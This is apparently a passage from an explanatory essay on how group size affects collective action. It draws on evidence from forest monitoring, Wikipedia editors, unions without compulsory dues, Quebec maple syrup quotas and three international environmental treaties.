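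Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, found that households spent the most time on monitoring in groups of eight or nine, at about 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover grew most with nine households, by 15.8 per cent between 2001 and 2007. The fitted curve implies a gain of about 9 per cent with one household and 11 per cent with 16, so the largest groups did worse than middle-sized ones but no worse than a household working alone.

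Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Each additional household made a member 15 per cent more likely to do no monitoring. But it strengthened the group's enforcement against free riders by 10 per cent, and strong enforcement cut free riding by 52 per cent. Taken at face value, these averages mean that enforcement offset only about a third of the extra free riding, so something else must help explain why effort rose with group size up to eight or nine households. Perhaps enforcement also made participants work harder.

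The administration gave larger groups more distant parcels and slightly higher payments. Distance and payment were both related to effort, but the relationships were linear and so could not produce a peak in effort. The pattern also remains when the two largest groups are left out. This is fairly good evidence that size itself mattered, although only for groups of up to 16 households.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes two studies of irrigation systems that found no significant relationship between the number of users and how well a system performed. Tang studied 37 farmer-run systems, most with between 7 and 300 users, and Lam studied 150 systems in Nepal, with up to 475. In Nepal, performance depended most on who ran the system. Farmer-governed systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced larger harvests than government systems in similar conditions.

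Ostrom warns that many other things change as groups grow. More users can share the fixed cost of a system of sanctions, but conflict probably increases when more users divide scarce water. Ostrom therefore suggests that performance rises with size at first and then falls. A study that tests only for a steady rise or decline could miss this pattern.

Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, also point out that a group's size may be as much a result of its institutions' success as a condition for it. A village that manages its forest well may keep its members and attract new ones, while a badly run one loses them. A survey of existing groups would then find that large groups do well, even if adding members to any given group would make cooperation harder. The Wolong study largely avoids this problem because the reserve's administration set the group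 sizes.

Many large systems that have lasted are made up of smaller ones. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom lists this nesting among the features of long-lived institutions. Small units can settle most daily problems face to face, and a larger body handles matters that affect several of them. She describes nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines that formed a federation to maintain a shared dam. The river often destroyed the dam, and rebuilding it took more labour than any one association could supply. Each association organised its own members, so the federation had to hold only nine groups to account instead of hundreds of farmers.

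Nesting therefore makes it easier to know who has contributed, which is the main difficulty in large groups according to Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem. But the associations can still free ride on one another, and some nested systems fail.

### When Wikipedia lost its audience

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese-language version, but they suddenly lost many of their readers and fellow editors.

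Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that the editors who still had access cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average. Models in which people care only about the total amount of a good predict that these editors would contribute more, just as each person gives more in a smaller group in the equal-wealth example.

Zhang and Zhu argue that editors get a social benefit from contributing, a kind of warm glow, which grows with the number of people in the group. Suppose an editor's pleasure from an hour's work is proportional to the number of people who will see it, and the strain of an extra hour is proportional to the hours she has already worked. Losing 40 per cent of her audience then makes her cut her hours by 40 per cent. The editors who appeared to value social contact most also reduced their contributions most, which supports this explanation.

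Olson allowed for social rewards too, but expected them to work mainly in small groups, where people know one another. On Wikipedia, social rewards seem to have grown with the size of the group. A larger audience adds to an author's satisfaction, and the extra readers don't make the article less useful to anyone else.

But the block changed more than the group's size. Editors lost particular people they worked with, and had fewer new articles to correct and fewer comments to answer. Some may also have doubted that the project had a future. In *Shocking the Crowd*, Zhang, Livneh and colleagues found that activity fell more on articles that had lost a larger fraction of their editors. This suggests that the loss of collaborators mattered, since a smaller readership or general pessimism about the project would probably have affected articles more evenly.

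An experiment in an online course isolated the effect of group size better by randomly assigning about 6,000 people to discussion forums of 125, 500 or 2,000 members. *Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person* reports that people in larger forums posted more on average. They asked for help about as often as people in small forums did, but replied to others much more. Most of the increase came from people who were especially responsive to social contact.

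Forum size clearly caused the increase in posting here, but part of the effect may be that larger forums offer more to reply to. Posting is also a weaker test of cooperation than paying for a public good, because people may post for the conversation. A minority produced most of the increase, so the average could rise without a similar rise in the share of people who contributed.

On Wikipedia, that share is tiny. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, about 250,000 volunteers edit Wikipedia, and people view its pages about 15 billion times a month. If a billion people read it, one reader in 4,000 is an editor. So few editors can sustain the encyclopedia because a fixed amount of writing can serve any number of readers, as with the software licence in Oliver and Marwell's example.

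### Unions without compulsory dues

Unlike Wikipedia, which cannot make its readers contribute, many unions have been able to make workers pay. A union contract usually covers everyone in a workplace, so a worker can get the wages it secures without joining. Olson thought most unions need compulsion, and he noticed that workers seemed to agree. Between 1947 and 1951, American law required a vote before a union could make membership compulsory at a workplace. Unions won 97 per cent of these votes, usually by huge margins, although very few members went to union meetings.

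Olson saw no contradiction in this. One person's attendance makes almost no difference to a large union, but a vote for compulsory membership is a vote to make everyone else pay too.

Several American states have since removed the compulsion through "right-to-work" laws, which ban contracts requiring workers to pay a union. In *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022) studied five states that adopted such laws after 2011. Five years after adoption, the share of workers in unions was about 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and wages were about 1 per cent lower. In Michigan, one of the five, about 17 per cent of workers belonged to a union before the law, so a 4-point drop would be roughly a quarter of the membership.

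Until June 2018, public employees in many US states who declined to join a union still had to pay it for bargaining on their behalf. The Supreme Court then ended these compulsory fees nationwide in *Janus v. AFSCME*. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, reported about 112,000 fee payers for 2017 and about 2,200 for 2018. Almost everyone who had paid only because they had to stopped at once.

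AFSCME's membership fell far less, even though members could now also leave and keep the contract's benefits. The fee payers had already declined to join, so they were not typical workers. Members may stay because they feel loyal to the union, because colleagues would disapprove if they left, or because the union offers them legal help and other services.

National figures also show that most people who could free ride do not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 16 million American workers with union contracts in 2024, of whom 1.8 million were not members, so about 89 per cent belonged to the union. Some of the workers covered were in private firms where payment was still compulsory, so the rate among those who had a choice is probably lower.

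Unions can lose many more members when a law also weakens them. In 2011, Wisconsin ended compulsory fees for most public employees, limited bargaining to basic pay and required unions to win a vote every year to stay certified. The state's largest teachers' union lost more than half of its members within about five years. Free riding cannot explain all of this loss, because a union is also worth less to its members when it can bargain over so little.

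Sweden shows how strong a selective incentive can be without compulsion. Swedish unions have close ties to the funds that provide most unemployment insurance, and many workers join both. In 2007 the government sharply raised the fees for these funds. The share of employees in unions fell from 77 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2008, according to the sociologist Anders Kjellberg. In 2014 the government reversed most of the increase, but membership did not recover.

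These changes all affected the consequences of staying out of the union, while the number of workers covered by each contract stayed about the same. They are therefore evidence about enforcement and selective incentives, and cannot show whether free riding is worse in larger unions.

### Seven thousand syrup producers

The Quebec maple syrup federation can rely on compulsion more than an American union can. High prices are a public good for producers, though not for their customers. Each producer wants the others to hold back supply while she sells as much as she can. With more than 7,000 producers, one producer's extra barrels have no visible effect on the price.

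Under Quebec law, a large enough vote of maple syrup producers can bind all of them, including those who voted against. The federation has set individual quotas since 2004. Producers may sell small containers directly to the public but must sell their bulk syrup through the federation, so it has a record of what each one delivers. It stores the surplus from good years in a reserve.

The federation can punish individual rule-breakers severely. *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that the federation had posted guards at the farm of Robert Hodge, who had refused to sell through it, and then seized his entire year's production, worth about 60,000 Canadian dollars.

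The federation shows that several thousand people can sustain a costly agreement for decades if it binds everyone and identifies each offender. No group of Quebec producers operates without these rules for comparison, so nobody can say how much discipline would have survived without them. But the federation cannot bind producers elsewhere, who benefit from its efforts to support the price and can sell as much as they like. American output rose from about 1.5 million gallons in 2004 to almost 5.9 million in 2024, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Better equipment explains part of that growth, but producers outside Quebec have certainly not limited their sales as Quebec's have.

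### Three environmental treaties

No such law binds countries, yet almost all of them have joined the main environmental treaties. This need not contradict the models in which only two, three or four countries sign, because those models assume that members make deep cuts, and a real treaty can require very little of its members.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
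|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 198, including every UN member | 192, but only 37 countries and the European Community had targets at first | 194, after the United States left in January 2026 |
| Main obligation | Phase out nearly 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 | Set a national target and report on progress |
| Penalty for staying out | Restrictions on trade with members | None | None |
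| Penalty for missing a target | Possible loss of trading rights and aid | A tougher target in the next period | None |

The Montreal Protocol has broad membership, and its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, so outsiders had fewer trading partners as more countries joined. Richer members pay into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs, which gives poorer countries another reason to join.

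These rules probably helped, but the United States, the largest country involved, hardly faced a dilemma. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites an American government estimate from the 1980s that cutting these chemicals would bring the United States benefits of about 1.4 trillion dollars, even if no other country did the same, at a cost of 21 billion. The country's private return was therefore far above 1, however many other countries there were.

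The treaty has also coped with cheating. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) showed from atmospheric measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back. The treaty had no inspectors who could enter Chinese factories, but scientists could find the source by measuring the air, and the Chinese government could punish the firms responsible.

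Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries that missed their targets had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. A country could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty. The United States never ratified it. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that all 36 countries that took part fully in that period met their obligations. Several did so easily because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed along with its industry in the 1990s. Perfect compliance can therefore mean that a treaty required little, or that the countries it would have constrained had left.

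Outsiders also undid some of what members achieved. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimate that accepting a Kyoto target reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent but had no effect on the emissions caused by what it consumed, because it imported more carbon-intensive goods. The second round of targets ran from 2013 to 2020, without Japan or Russia, and legally took effect only on its last day.

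The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Countries must report on their progress, but the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish them. Joining therefore requires almost nothing of a country beyond what it was already willing to do. The models would predict high membership under those conditions, and high membership is weak evidence of how much countries contribute.

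The *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, from the UN Environment Programme, projects warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. By the end of September 2025, only 60 members had submitted or announced new targets for 2035. The United States left on 27 January 2026 and faced no penalty under the agreement's terms.

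Some pressure now comes from outside the agreement. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that countries have a legal duty to set ambitious targets and try to meet them, though its opinion is not binding. Since January 2026, the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge gives exporters a reason to favour carbon pricing at home, but it is a much weaker incentive than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban because it covers only a few products, and only those sold to the EU.
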